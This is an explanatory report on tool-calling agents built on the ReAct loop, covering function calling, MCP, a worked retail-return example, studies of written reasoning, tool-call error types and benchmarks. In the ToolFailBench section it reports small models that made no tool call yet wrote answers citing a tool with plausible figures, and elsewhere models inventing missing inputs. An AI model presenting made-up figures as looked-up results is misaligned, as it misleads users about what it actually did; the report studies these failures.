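# Tool-calling agents built on the ReAct loop: choosing tools, chaining calls, and what agent and user each know

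## How a tool-calling agent works

A tool-calling agent is a language model plus software that lets it call tools in a loop. On its own, a language model only produces text. A tool is any software the model can call by name, such as a web search, a database query or a function that issues a refund. The model outputs the tool's name and inputs, and the surrounding software runs the tool and returns the result to the model, which then calls another tool or gives its answer. Companies use these agents to write code and handle customer requests, among many other things.

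When a model has no tools, the user has to carry out its plan. In *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, Granados (2026) describes a model that suggests a list of steps and guesses at whatever it cannot see, while the user opens the calendar, creates the ticket and sends the email by hand. An agent carries out those steps itself, but the user then often has only the agent's word that the email went out, which they would have known if they had sent it themselves.

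In this report, the user is the person who makes the request and receives the agent's report. The operator is the person or organisation that deploys the agent and is responsible for it, such as a shop that runs a customer-service agent on its website. The harness is the software that runs the model's tool calls and returns the results to the model.

### The ReAct loop

The pattern that most of these agents follow comes from *ReAct* (2022), by Yao, Zhao and colleagues, whose title joins "reasoning" and "acting". It starts from a standard description of an agent in an environment. At step t the agent receives an observation oₜ and takes an action aₜ from a set A of possible actions. Everything that has happened so far makes up the context:

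cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

A policy, written π(aₜ | cₜ), gives the probability of each possible action aₜ in the context cₜ. In a tool-calling agent, the language model is the policy, the context is its input text, and the action is the text it writes next.

The difficulty is that the right action can depend on a good deal of reasoning that appears nowhere in the context. Yao and colleagues dealt with this by enlarging the set of actions from A to Â = A ∪ L, where L is the space of language, meaning any text the model could write. An action taken from L is a thought. It does nothing to the environment, so no observation comes back, and the only thing that changes is the context:

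cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, âₜ)

A tool call adds both the call and the tool's observation to the context, while a thought adds only its own text. That text still affects what the model does next, because the model chooses each action based on the context. Once the model has written "the order has arrived, so the customer can return it", it is more likely to call the return tool, even though the shop's database has not changed. Yao and colleagues list several uses for thoughts: splitting a goal into smaller ones, extracting relevant facts from a long observation, supplying common sense or arithmetic, tracking progress, and changing a plan that has failed.

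Because L has no limit, an agent would have little chance of learning from scratch which thoughts are worth writing. Yao and colleagues therefore used Google's PaLM-540B, which could already process language well, and left its weights unchanged. They put a few complete examples in the prompt, six for one set of questions and three for another. People had written these examples by typing their own thoughts above the actions they took. For question answering, the examples alternated strictly between thought, action and observation. For longer tasks, such as finding objects in a simulated house, the model determined when to write a thought.

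Later work often writes the loop in a form closer to the agents now in use. Shen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Small LLMs Are Weak Tool Learners*, give it as

rₜ, aₜ = M(P, τₜ₋₁, q)

where M is the model, P the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), q the user's request and τₜ₋₁ the trajectory so far, that is, all earlier thoughts, actions and observations. The model produces a thought rₜ and an action aₜ. In the last step the action is the final answer, or the model gives up, and no observation follows. This notation separates two things that the original formula folds into the context. The operator's rules and the user's words both enter at every step, as text in the same input. Apart from what the model learned in training, it has nothing else to go on.

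### From lines of text to function calls

In the 2022 version, a tool call was a line of text in an agreed form. For questions about Wikipedia, the model had three actions. `search[entity]` returned the first five sentences of that entity's page, or five similar titles if there was no such page. `lookup[string]` returned the next sentence containing the string, like the find command in a browser, and `finish[answer]` ended the run. Software had to recognise the action in the model's output before running it and adding the observation below, so it couldn't run a line in the wrong form.

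OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) announced new versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 trained to detect when a request needs a function and to respond with JSON (a text format made of named fields) that fits the function's definition. Training models to use the format was more dependable than showing them examples in the prompt. In *OpenAI*, a blog note from the same day, the developer Simon Willison called this "effectively an implementation of the ReAct pattern", with models trained to carry it out.

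The model still runs nothing. Anthropic's *How tool use works* sets out the loop for tools that the operator's own application runs:

1. The harness sends the model the user's message and a list of available tools.
2. The model responds with a structured request containing a tool's name and its inputs, and stops.
3. The harness runs the tool.
4. The harness sends a new request with the original messages, the model's response and the tool's result.
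5. The cycle repeats from step 2 until the model stops for some other reason, normally because it has written its answer.

OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same sequence. Because the model only requests a call, the harness can check the inputs, ask a person for approval or decline to run it. By default the model decides whether to call a tool and how many to call, and it may request several at once. A developer can force a particular call or forbid calls. OpenAI offers a strict setting that makes the inputs conform to the tool's definition, but it doesn't ensure that they are correct. For example, the model could supply a valid order number that belongs to the wrong order.

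Some tools run outside the operator's application. For instance, Anthropic runs web searches on its own servers, and the model may search several times before the application receives anything. OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* describes a newer variant in which the model writes a short program that makes several calls and condenses the intermediate results. Both approaches keep the basic cycle, but part of it happens outside the application's control.

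The model's thoughts have changed more than its calls have. Anthropic's *Thinking* describes separate blocks of reasoning that come before the model's answer and can also come between tool calls. Anthropic's *Thinking in tool and multi-turn workflows* gives an example in which a user asks how the revenue from 150 units at $50 each compares with the monthly average. The model thinks, calls a calculator and gets 7,500. It thinks again, queries a database and gets 5,200, then works out in a final thought that the first figure is 44% higher. This sequence is almost the same as the 2022 ReAct loop. Without thinking between calls, the model reasons once at the start and goes straight from the first result to the next call.

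In 2022 anyone with the transcript could read the agent's thoughts. Now Anthropic returns at most a summary written by a different model, and its recent models return an empty field by default. The reasoning block also includes an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which the harness has to send back unmodified so that the model can continue from it. OpenAI's hosted models do not provide the raw reasoning either, according to OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*.

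### Tool descriptions and MCP

The model never receives a tool's code. What it has in advance is the tool description: the tool's name, its purpose and its parameters. A shop's tool for returns might have this one:

```json
{
  "name": "return_delivered_order_items",
  "description": "Request a return for items in a delivered order. Get the customer's explicit yes first.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
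    "properties": {
      "order_id": {"type": "string", "description": "Order number, e.g. #W7310"},
      "item_ids": {"type": "array", "items": {"type": "string"}},
      "payment_method_id": {"type": "string", "description": "Where the refund goes"}
    },
    "required": ["order_id", "item_ids", "payment_method_id"]
  }
}
```

OpenAI inserts function descriptions into the system message, in a syntax its models learned in training, so they take up room in the context like any other text. OpenAI suggests that developers check whether an intern could use the function correctly given only its description.

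In 2024, Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools to models. An MCP server offers a set of tools, and a client inside the operator's application connects to it. The client sends the request `tools/list` and receives the tools' descriptions. When the model picks a tool, the client sends `tools/call` with the tool's name and inputs, and the server returns the result. The current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), builds each tool definition around a name, a description and an input schema, as did the first version, Model Context Protocol (2024). Model Context Protocol (2026) reported in July that the main software kits for the standard were getting close to half a billion downloads a month.

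A tool that fails can return an error flag and an explanation, for example that a departure date is in the past, and the model can then try again with a different date. A server can also respond with a request for more input from the user, such as a user name or a confirmation, before it completes the call. Since the July 2026 version, the protocol itself keeps no session between calls. If one tool creates a shopping basket, the server returns an identifier for it, and the model has to include that identifier in every later call that concerns the basket.

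MCP standardises how tool descriptions reach the model and how calls reach the tools. It leaves the model to choose which tool to use, so the specification describes tools as "model-controlled". The specification also recommends, but does not require, that a human always be able to deny a call.

### Returning a water bottle

A small case shows the parts together. Maya Ortiz, a shopper, has bought a water bottle from an online shop and writes to its agent: she wants to return the bottle and know how much she will get back. She gives her name and zip code. The shop is the operator, and its system prompt contains these rules:

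- Identify the customer before discussing an order.
- Accept returns only from delivered orders, with one return request per order.
- Send refunds to the original payment method or to a gift card already on file.
- Before changing any record, state the details and get an explicit yes.

The tool names below come from tau-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents; the shopper, the order and the prices are fictional.

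| Step | Thought | Call or message | What comes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I have to identify the customer first. A name and zip code will do. | `find_user_id_by_name_zip("Maya", "Ortiz", "60614")` | `maya_ortiz_4821` |
| 2 | She gave no order number. Her profile should list her orders. | `get_user_details("maya_ortiz_4821")` | One order, #W7310; one payment method, `credit_card_1187` |
| 3 | I need to check that the bottle is in this order and that the order has arrived. | `get_order_details("#W7310")` | Delivered. Water bottle, item 6534, $46.25; desk lamp, item 2190, $153.00. Paid with `credit_card_1187` |
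| 4 | The bottle qualifies. A return changes the record, so I need a yes. | Message: I can return the water bottle and refund $46.25 to your card ending in 1187. Shall I go ahead? | Yes, please. |
| 5 | She has confirmed. | `return_delivered_order_items("#W7310", ["6534"], "credit_card_1187")` | Status: return requested. Item: 6534. Refund to: `credit_card_1187` |
| 6 | The request went through. I can report the amount. | Message: Your return is set up, and $46.25 will go back to your card ending in 1187. | |

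The calls in steps 1 to 3 only read the shop's records, and only step 5 changes them. At step 4 the model outputs text without a tool call, so the harness stops looping and passes the text to the shopper, whose reply enters the context and restarts the loop. Nearly every call relies on an earlier observation. The user ID comes from step 1, the order number from step 2, and the item number from step 3. The refund figure in the final message also comes from step 3, because the return tool's response contains no amount.

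The full record of thoughts, calls, observations and messages is the trajectory of the run. Nobody involved has all of the relevant information.

| | User (the shopper) | Agent | Operator (the shop) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages between shopper and agent | Yes | Yes | Yes, in the log |
| The shop's return rules | No | Yes | Yes, it wrote them |
| Tool calls and observations | No, unless the application displays them | Yes | Yes, usually afterwards |
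| The agent's thoughts | No | Yes | A summary or nothing, depending on the model and settings |
| What the shopper wants but has not said | Yes | No | No |

Suppose the shopper is also unsure about the desk lamp and plans to decide next week. Both of the agent's messages to her were accurate, but she does not know that the shop accepts only one return request per order, or that she used it up by saying yes. The agent had that rule in its context from the start and the line listing the lamp from step 3, but it could not have known that she was thinking of returning the lamp.

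An application can show users some of this information while the agent is still working. Model Context Protocol recommends showing users which tools the model can use, indicating visibly when it calls one, and displaying the inputs before sending them. In this run, the shopper would have seen the order number, the item number and the card at step 5, but not the rule about a single return, which isn't among the call's inputs.

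## What the written reasoning adds

Every thought takes time and uses tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and that providers charge for), so it is worthwhile only if it improves the agent's actions. The direct test is to compare an agent that writes thoughts with one that goes straight from each observation to the next call.

### The 2022 experiments

Yao and colleagues made this comparison by removing parts of their own example trajectories. One version kept only the actions and observations. Another kept only the thoughts, so the examples showed a model reasoning from memory, a method called chain of thought. Every version ran on PaLM-540B.

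Two of the tests used Wikipedia. Each HotpotQA question requires facts from at least two passages. In FEVER, the model has to classify a claim as supported by Wikipedia, refuted by it, or neither.

| What the examples showed | HotpotQA, % correct | FEVER, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answer only | 28.7 | 57.1 |
| Thoughts only | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Actions only | 25.7 | 58.9 |
| Thoughts and actions (ReAct) | 27.4 | 60.9 |

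Adding thoughts to actions gained about two points on each test. On HotpotQA, though, ReAct did worse than reasoning from memory, and slightly worse than answering with no reasoning or tools. The Wikipedia search tool was deliberately much weaker than the best retrieval software of the time. Combining ReAct with reasoning from memory gave the best results. On HotpotQA, the model scored 35.1% when it tried ReAct first and, if it had no answer after seven steps, took a majority vote among 21 answers reasoned from memory.

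The gains were much larger on tasks that took many actions. ALFWorld is a text game set in a simulated house, where a task such as examining a sheet of paper under a desk lamp can take more than 50 steps. Yao and colleagues tried six prompts on 134 games. The best ReAct prompt succeeded in 71% of them and the worst in 48%, while the best acting-only prompt succeeded in 45%. Without written thoughts, the model failed to break the goal into parts or lost track of what it had already done. On WebShop, where the agent has to buy a product that fits a written request, ReAct succeeded 40.0% of the time, compared with 30.1% for acting only and 59.6% for human experts.

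To see how ReAct and the reasoning-only method failed, Yao and colleagues labelled 200 HotpotQA trajectories by hand, 50 correct and 50 incorrect from each method.

| Cause of failure | ReAct | Reasoning only |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning error, including repeated steps | 47% | 16% |
| Search returned nothing useful | 23% | Does not apply |
| Hallucinated reasoning or facts | 0% | 56% |
| Right answer, different wording from the reference | 29% | 28% |

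Access to Wikipedia nearly eliminated invented facts, but the agent could now get stuck repeating the same thoughts and actions or fail to recover from an empty search. The 0% hallucination rate covers only ReAct's failures. Of its correct answers, 6% relied on hallucinated reasoning or facts, compared with 14% of those from reasoning alone.

### Were the examples doing the work?

The ALFWorld result was the strongest evidence for thoughts and the first to draw a serious challenge. In *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) pointed out that the original prompts always paired a task with two solved examples of the same type. An agent told to put a soap bottle in the toilet, for example, was first shown how to put a spray bottle there. They argued that the model was mostly copying the examples.

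To test this, they changed the examples and left the tasks alone. They moved all the thoughts to the beginning, replaced them with a placebo ("take a deep breath and work on this problem step by step"), swapped the names of objects and places for synonyms, or used examples of a different type of task. Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?*, added the acting-only comparison and the WebShop test. Their ALFWorld success rates include these:

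| Examples in the prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Instruct | GPT-4 (June 2023) | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ReAct | 27.6% | 50.7% | 26.7% | 56.6% |
| No thoughts | 34.3% | 44.0% | 70.0% | 43.3% |
| All thoughts at the start | 46.6% | 61.9% | 40.0% | 50.0% |
| Placebo thoughts | 30.0% | 41.0% | 36.6% | 30.0% |
| Synonyms for objects and places | 1.6% | 47.6% | 10.0% | 50.0% |
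| Both examples from another type of task | 1.6% | 5.2% | 3.3% | 6.6% |

The last row is the most damaging for ReAct because every model failed almost every time when given examples of the wrong type. In a further test, GPT-3.5 Instruct's success rate fell from 52% to 9% when the examples showed how to put away one object and the task was to put away two. GPT-4 did far better with no thoughts than with the original ReAct prompt.

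The evidence that the content of thoughts hardly matters is weaker. The placebo made little difference to GPT-3.5 Turbo's score, but it lowered Claude 3 Opus's from 56.6% to 30.0%. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus played only 60 games per version, and the 95% confidence intervals extend about ten points either way, so some of the smaller differences could be noise. The WebShop results add little evidence because every model scored in single digits with every prompt.

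These tests may also have measured more than the agent's ability to plan. The ALFWorld prompt had no list of commands, so the agent could learn how the game worked only from the examples. When the examples came from another type of task, they might lack a command the agent needed as well as a suitable plan, although Bhambri and colleagues note that different types share up to 80% of their actions. GPT-4o scored zero on ALFWorld with every prompt because it added explanations to its commands, and the game's software couldn't read the result. Its score shows that it failed to copy the format, but is little evidence of whether it could plan.

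### Models trained to reason and call tools

Agents now usually get tool descriptions instead of the solved examples in the 2022 prompts, and developers train the models to call functions, so the finding about similar examples doesn't apply directly to them. When Yao and colleagues tested smaller versions of PaLM, ReAct was the worst of the four prompting methods. After further training on 3,000 successful trajectories, it became the best, and the trained 8-billion-parameter model using ReAct beat every prompting method on the 62-billion-parameter model. Trained agents could still depend on having seen similar tasks in training, which is harder for outsiders to check.

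The other half of the critique was that the thoughts add little, but newer experiments on trained models suggest otherwise. In *DeepTool* (2026), models trained to think between tool calls clearly outperformed models trained to call the same tools without thinking, especially on competition mathematics. *PRIOR* (2026) studied reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour leads to correct answers. Models that kept using tools after this training wrote longer reasoning before their first three calls than they had at the start. Since nobody had asked for longer reasoning, this suggests that it helped, but the length could also be a side effect of the training.

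*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* (2025) found that the strongest models thought for longer and called tools less often, and that over 70% of their calls succeeded. Weaker models called tools often after little thought, and a much smaller share of their calls succeeded. A stronger model might be better at both thinking and calling tools, so this pattern doesn't show that longer thinking makes calls succeed.

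For narrower decisions, the benefit often disappears. *ToolSearcher* (2026) switched thinking on and off in three general-purpose models searching a large collection for suitable tools, and thinking did not improve their overall choices. In *How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents* (2026), thinking helped Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus understand a physical scene and plan what to do, but their success at precise actions such as alignment and navigation fell. *Thinking Is Not Telling* (2026) found no consistent benefit from making customer-service agents think before every step.

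*Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes three ways a thought can make an action worse. Sometimes the model worked out a calculation in its reasoning and gave a confident wrong answer, whereas without thinking it had correctly called the code tool. Sometimes it guessed the answer while thinking and then wrote a search query to confirm it. It also sometimes decided that an online document was inaccessible before trying to fetch it. All three can happen because thoughts sit in the context alongside observations, so the model can treat its own guess as an observation.

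These results support a limited version of the 2022 claim. Thinking tends to help when the agent has to plan and keep track of many steps, as in ALFWorld, and it helps much less when the agent only has to pick a tool or carry out a precise movement. The results don't settle whether an overseer can rely on the thoughts to learn why the agent acted.

### Which additions are worth their cost

Written thoughts can raise an agent's success rate without being worth what they cost. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) tested a group of agents on visual puzzles, in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few example grids. One agent had a scratchpad for its thoughts. Removing the scratchpad lowered the share of puzzles solved within two attempts from 57.50% to 51.75% and cut the cost by 32%. A single call to the model with chain-of-thought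 reasoning solved 30.00%, so most of the full system's improvement over that came from its other parts, which included splitting the work between specialised agents and checking proposed solutions by running them as code.

Keeping old thoughts uses additional tokens, because the model has to read them again at every later step. Two studies reached opposite results on whether keeping them helps. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, trained its M2 model to alternate between thinking and calling tools with all of its earlier thoughts in view. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) found that keeping those thoughts consistently improved performance, most of all in software engineering and long web searches. But in *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (2026), deleting all earlier thinking raised an agent's average score on 80 tasks from 62.67 to 71.78 and cut its token use by 62.9%.

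Training may explain part of the conflict. A model that has learned to rely on its earlier thoughts could do badly when they are removed, while another model might mostly be rereading old mistakes. The second result is also uneven, since two of the four groups of 20 tasks supplied nearly all of the gain. Removing old thoughts also changed which tools the agent called and when it stopped, which accounts for part of the saving in tokens. An operator can't assume that either result will hold for a different model or kind of task.

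More elaborate versions of the loop also have a mixed record. The LATS agent explores several ReAct trajectories as branches of a tree before choosing one. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) compared LATS and other complex agents with simple baselines and found them no more accurate, though some cost orders of magnitude more. With GPT-3.5, LATS took over two hours on some tasks.

Even the plain loop isn't always worth paying for. In *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems* (2026), ReAct averaged 0.56 for correctness across a set of benchmarks, the same as hand-written prompts with a single model call. The single prompts could not succeed on benchmarks where the agent must look up or change real records, such as tau-bench. On some tasks, developers made their systems very cheap by moving steps from the language model to ordinary code.

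### A loop against a fixed form

Narasimhan (2026), in *Less Is More*, tested how far that handover can go. The setting was static analysis, which means examining a program's code without running it. A tool called Joern turns the code into a large graph, and developers search the graph in a specialised query language that few of them know. Narasimhan compared three ways for a language model to turn a request in plain English into a result:

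- In direct generation, the model writes the query itself.
- In the constrained design, the model fills in a JSON form with fixed fields, such as where some data starts and where it ends up. Ordinary code then turns the form into a query.
- In the agentic design, the model works in a ReAct loop with five analysis tools and up to ten steps.

To trace how user input reaches the database, a model using the form has to name the starting point and the database call, but it doesn't need to know query syntax. In the loop, it has to choose a tool and its inputs at every step and then combine the results.

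On 20 tasks, each run three times with Qwen 2.5 72B, the constrained design returned the correct result 58.3% of the time, compared with 43.3% for direct generation and 25.0% for the ReAct loop. The loop also used about eight times as many tokens on average as the constrained design. It solved six tasks at least once, and the constrained design solved those six plus seven more, so running both would not have solved any additional tasks.

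Narasimhan found three recurring problems in the loop. The agent sometimes reasoned wrongly about a large, partly relevant set of results from a tool. It also kept exploring without getting closer to an answer, and in 8 of the 60 runs it used all ten steps without giving one. Sometimes a tool returned the correct result and the agent garbled it in the final answer.

The comparison favoured the form in some ways. Narasimhan wrote the code behind it by hand to cover every task in the benchmark, and a request that doesn't fit the form would need more code. The scoring also put the loop at a disadvantage, because it compared the agent's written answer with the reference output, while the other two designs produced output that software could compare directly. Giving credit for partial overlap raised the loop's score only to 35.0%. The models date from 2024, and stronger ones might get lost less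 often. With small models, the form's advantage over direct generation shrank to three to five points, because these models often filled in the form incorrectly.

The study is good evidence against using a free loop when the operator can predict the kinds of request and write code to handle them. It doesn't show that thoughts were the problem, since Narasimhan didn't test the loop without them. Narasimhan limits the claim to areas with this much formal structure, and accepts that a model's ability to plan and improvise is useful where nobody can specify the steps in advance.

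That flexibility is one reason benchmark builders still use the plain loop as a baseline. It needs only a list of tools and a request, so the same harness can run on thousands of different tools without anyone writing a form for each task. Using the same loop for every model also makes the models easier to compare, because a difference in scores could otherwise come from the software around them. *VAKRA* (Naik, Murthi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark with more than 8,000 callable functions, kept the ReAct harness fixed for this reason.

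## Where a single tool call goes wrong

Even with the harness fixed, a success rate doesn't show what an agent did wrong. Each tool call involves four decisions: whether to call a tool at all, which tool to call, what inputs to give it, and how to use the result. The shop's agent could have failed at any of them while handling the water bottle.

| Decision | Error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to call | No call when one was needed | The agent quotes a refund without looking up the order |
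| | Needless call | The shopper says thank you and the agent fetches her order again |
| Which tool | Wrong tool | The agent tries to cancel the delivered order |
| | Invented tool | The agent calls `refund_item`, which the shop doesn't have |
| Which inputs | Missing input | The return request has no payment method |
| | Malformed input | The agent sends one item number where the tool expects a list |
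| | Wrong value | The agent sends item 2190, the desk lamp |
| How to use the result | Ignored result | The order shows $46.25 and the agent quotes another price |
| | Fabrication | The tool returns no date and the agent promises the refund by Friday |

Errors in the first two decisions are selection errors, and errors in the inputs are argument errors. Researchers classify these errors slightly differently. *ToolMATH* (2026), for example, has a separate category for repeating an identical call. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a synthesis of 27 papers, discusses a list of seven error types that separates wrong input names, types and values.

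The error that shows up in scoring isn't always the first one the agent made. If an agent picks the wrong tool and then fills in that tool's inputs correctly, a scorer comparing inputs may report an argument error. *ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) therefore traces each failure back to the earliest decision that could have caused it. Otherwise, a developer might rewrite the parameter descriptions when the agent had actually confused two similar tools.

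### The product rule

A call is correct only if both the tool and its inputs are correct, so the two rates multiply. If an agent picks the right tool 95% of the time, and gets the inputs right in 92% of the cases where it picked the right tool, then

P(correct call) = P(right tool) × P(right inputs | right tool) = 0.95 × 0.92 = 0.874

or 87.4%. Of the 12.6% of calls that fail, 5 points come from selection and 7.6 from inputs. The 92% has to be a conditional rate, counted only over calls to the right tool. An argument score averaged over all calls would already include some of the selection errors, and multiplying by it would count them twice.

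The rule also applies to the other two decisions. Suppose the agent recognises 98% of the cases that need a tool and uses the result properly after 97% of correct calls. It then handles about 83% of those cases correctly (0.98 × 0.874 × 0.97), although no single rate is below 92%.

### Skipped calls and ignored results

*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) measured whether a model decides correctly to call a tool and how it uses the result. The benchmark has 1,000 single-question tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. In 750 of them, the model needs a mock tool that returns a different value from the one the model would probably remember, so the final answer shows which value the model used. The other 250 are controls, which the model should answer directly even though it has the same tools.

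Each run had two steps. The model saw the question and decided whether to call a tool. If it made a call, the harness ran the mock tool and asked for a final answer with further calls switched off. Soni gave each response one label, by majority vote between a rule-based classifier and two language models acting as judges. A skip means that the model made no valid call, so a malformed call can count as a skip too. These are the rates for 10 of the 19 models:

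| Model | Correct use, % | Skipped tool, % | Ignored result, % | Fabricated output, % | Needless call on controls, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 86.3 | 11.8 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 82.7 | 12.1 | 4.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 79.3 | 19.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3 | 15.6 | 4.4 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 79.1 | 14.2 | 5.5 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 79.0 | 18.6 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
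| Gemma-4-31B | 78.1 | 19.1 | 2.7 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 75.8 | 17.5 | 4.3 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.6 | 24.2 | 11.2 | 2.0 | 77.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.3 | 20.6 | 30.4 | 1.6 | 98.4 |

Skipping the tool was the most common failure on the 750 tool tasks for every model except Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen3.6-27B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the same success rate, but Claude ignored tool results about six times as often, while Qwen skipped more calls. The two Llama models made needless calls on most of the controls and still skipped more than a fifth of the calls they needed. Size doesn't explain the needless calls, because Qwen2.5-72B is about as large as Llama-3.1-70B and made none.

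Soni left two small models out of the ranking because they made no valid calls on the tool tasks. Some of their answers still began with "Per" and a tool's name, followed by plausible figures. A user reading such an answer would think the agent had looked the figures up. For one of the models, Mistral-7B, the lack of valid calls may have been partly due to the software that reads them.

The design rewards complete trust in the tool. An agent would fail for questioning a share price far from any the model learned in training, even though a broken tool could also return such a price. The mock results were also clean, and an agent that rarely ignores a clear result may still do badly with a messy one. Zheng and colleagues tampered with different parts of the call in 15,456 test cases, for example by making tool names vague or adding misleading values to results. Across seven models, changes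 to the tool's output hurt performance the most.

### Decoy tools

ToolFailBench has no label for picking the wrong tool. Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Diagnosing Tool-Selection Reasoning in LLM Agents with Canary Tools*, studied that error by planting decoys among 12 working tools for weather, mathematics, files, search and databases. Each of the six kinds of decoy had a different flaw, so a model's choice of decoy gives some indication of what it overlooked. Each percentage below is the share of tasks containing a given decoy in which the model called it at least once. "Hosted" is the average of six models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

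| Decoy | What is wrong with it | Hosted | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability mirage | Advertises power that the task doesn't need | 21.6% | 19.7% | 28.4% |
| Prerequisite blindness | Needs a login that its description omits | 9.4% | 20.9% | 18.1% |
| Granularity trap | Too narrow, such as weather for one fixed city | 2.7% | 10.6% | 2.4% |
| Semantic decoy | A reworded copy that returns old, stored data | 2.1% | 14.4% | 11.7% |
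| Temporal decoy | Carries an outdated date or version | 0.9% | 25.5% | 16.7% |
| Parameter trap | Requires an input the agent can't supply, such as a key | 0.8% | 24.5% | 29.2% |

The hosted models mostly avoided four of the six decoys but often chose a tool that sounded more powerful. When asked to convert 5 miles to kilometres, GPT-4.1 called `advanced_convert_units`, which was described as "research-grade", instead of `convert_units`. The seriousness of that error depends on the drawbacks of the more powerful tool. The hidden login requirement is a questionable test of reasoning, since an agent can hardly allow for a requirement that the description leaves out.

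Anand and Chattaraj ran eight models on 120 tasks with no decoys, with decoys of selected types, and with all six types. They repeated each combination three times, which made 8,640 runs. This table covers the runs with selected types:

| Model | Tier | Average share of a task's calls that went to decoys |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Frontier | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Middle | 3.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Middle | 4.1% |
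| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Frontier | 4.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | Frontier | 17.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | Small | 29.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | Middle | 31.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Small | 37.8% |

They conclude that a model's capability tier doesn't predict its susceptibility. Sonnet, a middle-tier model, did far better than the frontier model GPT-5.2, and GPT-4.1 did about as badly as the small models. They also suggest that a provider's cheaper model can be the safer one, but the evidence is thin because it rests on two Gemini models whose results differ by less than a percentage point and have overlapping confidence intervals. At Anthropic and OpenAI, the frontier model was less susceptible than the cheaper one. The study covers only eight models, which is enough to show that an operator shouldn't rely on the tier label but not that capability is irrelevant.

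Some agents switched to a correct tool after calling a decoy. Opus 4.8 did so in 82% of such runs, though there were only 11, and Llama 3.1 8B did so in 18% of 162. Planting all six types of decoy at once usually made the hosted models less likely to call one, perhaps because so many near-copies made them attend more closely to the descriptions.

### Missing inputs

An agent can choose the right tool and still leave out a required input. In *Error Analysis of Agentic Tool-Augmented Reasoning in LLMs on NeurIPS CURE-Bench Challenge*, Demirhan, Ma and colleagues (2026) audited logs from a competition in which agents answer questions about medical treatment, using tools such as databases of drug labels. Across 2,079 questions, they counted 342,515 calls that failed because a required parameter was missing, more than 99% of all failures. That is about 165 failed calls per question, so the logs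 probably record the same few faults repeating many times. The percentage is therefore weak evidence of how often agents in general forget an input.

Schema enforcement, such as OpenAI's strict setting, can now prevent the model from omitting a required field, misspelling a field's name or sending text where the tool expects a number. But the model still has to fill in every required field, so if the user never gave a value, it may make one up. The tool will then accept a call that it would have rejected if the field had been missing.

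Albayaydh and colleagues describe earlier work in which models given incomplete instructions tended to invent plausible values when they should have asked the user. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025) examined 900 trajectories and found models replacing missing entities with plausible alternatives. When handling a return, an agent that does this could send the refund to a payment method the shopper never chose. Developers can make guessing less likely by letting the field hold an explicit "not provided" value, which the harness can turn into a question for the user.

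### How a call is scored

Benchmarks check calls in three main ways, and each overlooks something.

The least demanding way to check a tool call is to compare its structure with a reference answer. Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, parse the call into a syntax tree, which separates the function's name from its inputs, so a program can check each part without running the call. This works for thousands of functions. But the scorer can reject a valid call that the reference didn't anticipate, such as one with a date in another accepted format, and the comparison doesn't show whether the call would have worked.

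Another way to check a call is to execute it and compare the result with the expected one. This accepts differently worded calls that give the same result, but it needs a working tool whose answers don't change between runs. It can also pass a wrong call that happens to return the right value.

The last is to let the agent finish and compare the end state, such as the shop's database, with the expected one. This lets the agent take any route to the goal. But if the correct outcome is to change nothing, an agent that does nothing can pass. The database also doesn't record what the agent told the user, so the agent could return the bottle correctly, quote the wrong refund, and still pass.

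These gaps affect a good share of results. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026), experts reviewed 496 tasks from four benchmarks and disagreed with the official verdict on 92 of them (18.5%). Some of those benchmarks use a language model as the judge, which handles varied answers better but is less stable. On one of them, 23 evaluations of the same setup gave scores from 57.9% to 76.8%. The audit used only one agent per benchmark, and it introduced a competing benchmark, which gave the team some interest in finding faults.

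### The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard

BFCL, currently at V4, is the usual benchmark for function calling. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) lists eight categories of single-turn tasks, ranging from one simple Python call to several independent calls in response to a real user's query. The paper's own scorer gives credit only if every required call is made with correct inputs, so two correct calls out of three get no credit. According to EvalScope's *BFCL-v4*, V4 also tests web search, memory and sensitivity to format, and it has 800 multi-turn tasks with a scripted user.

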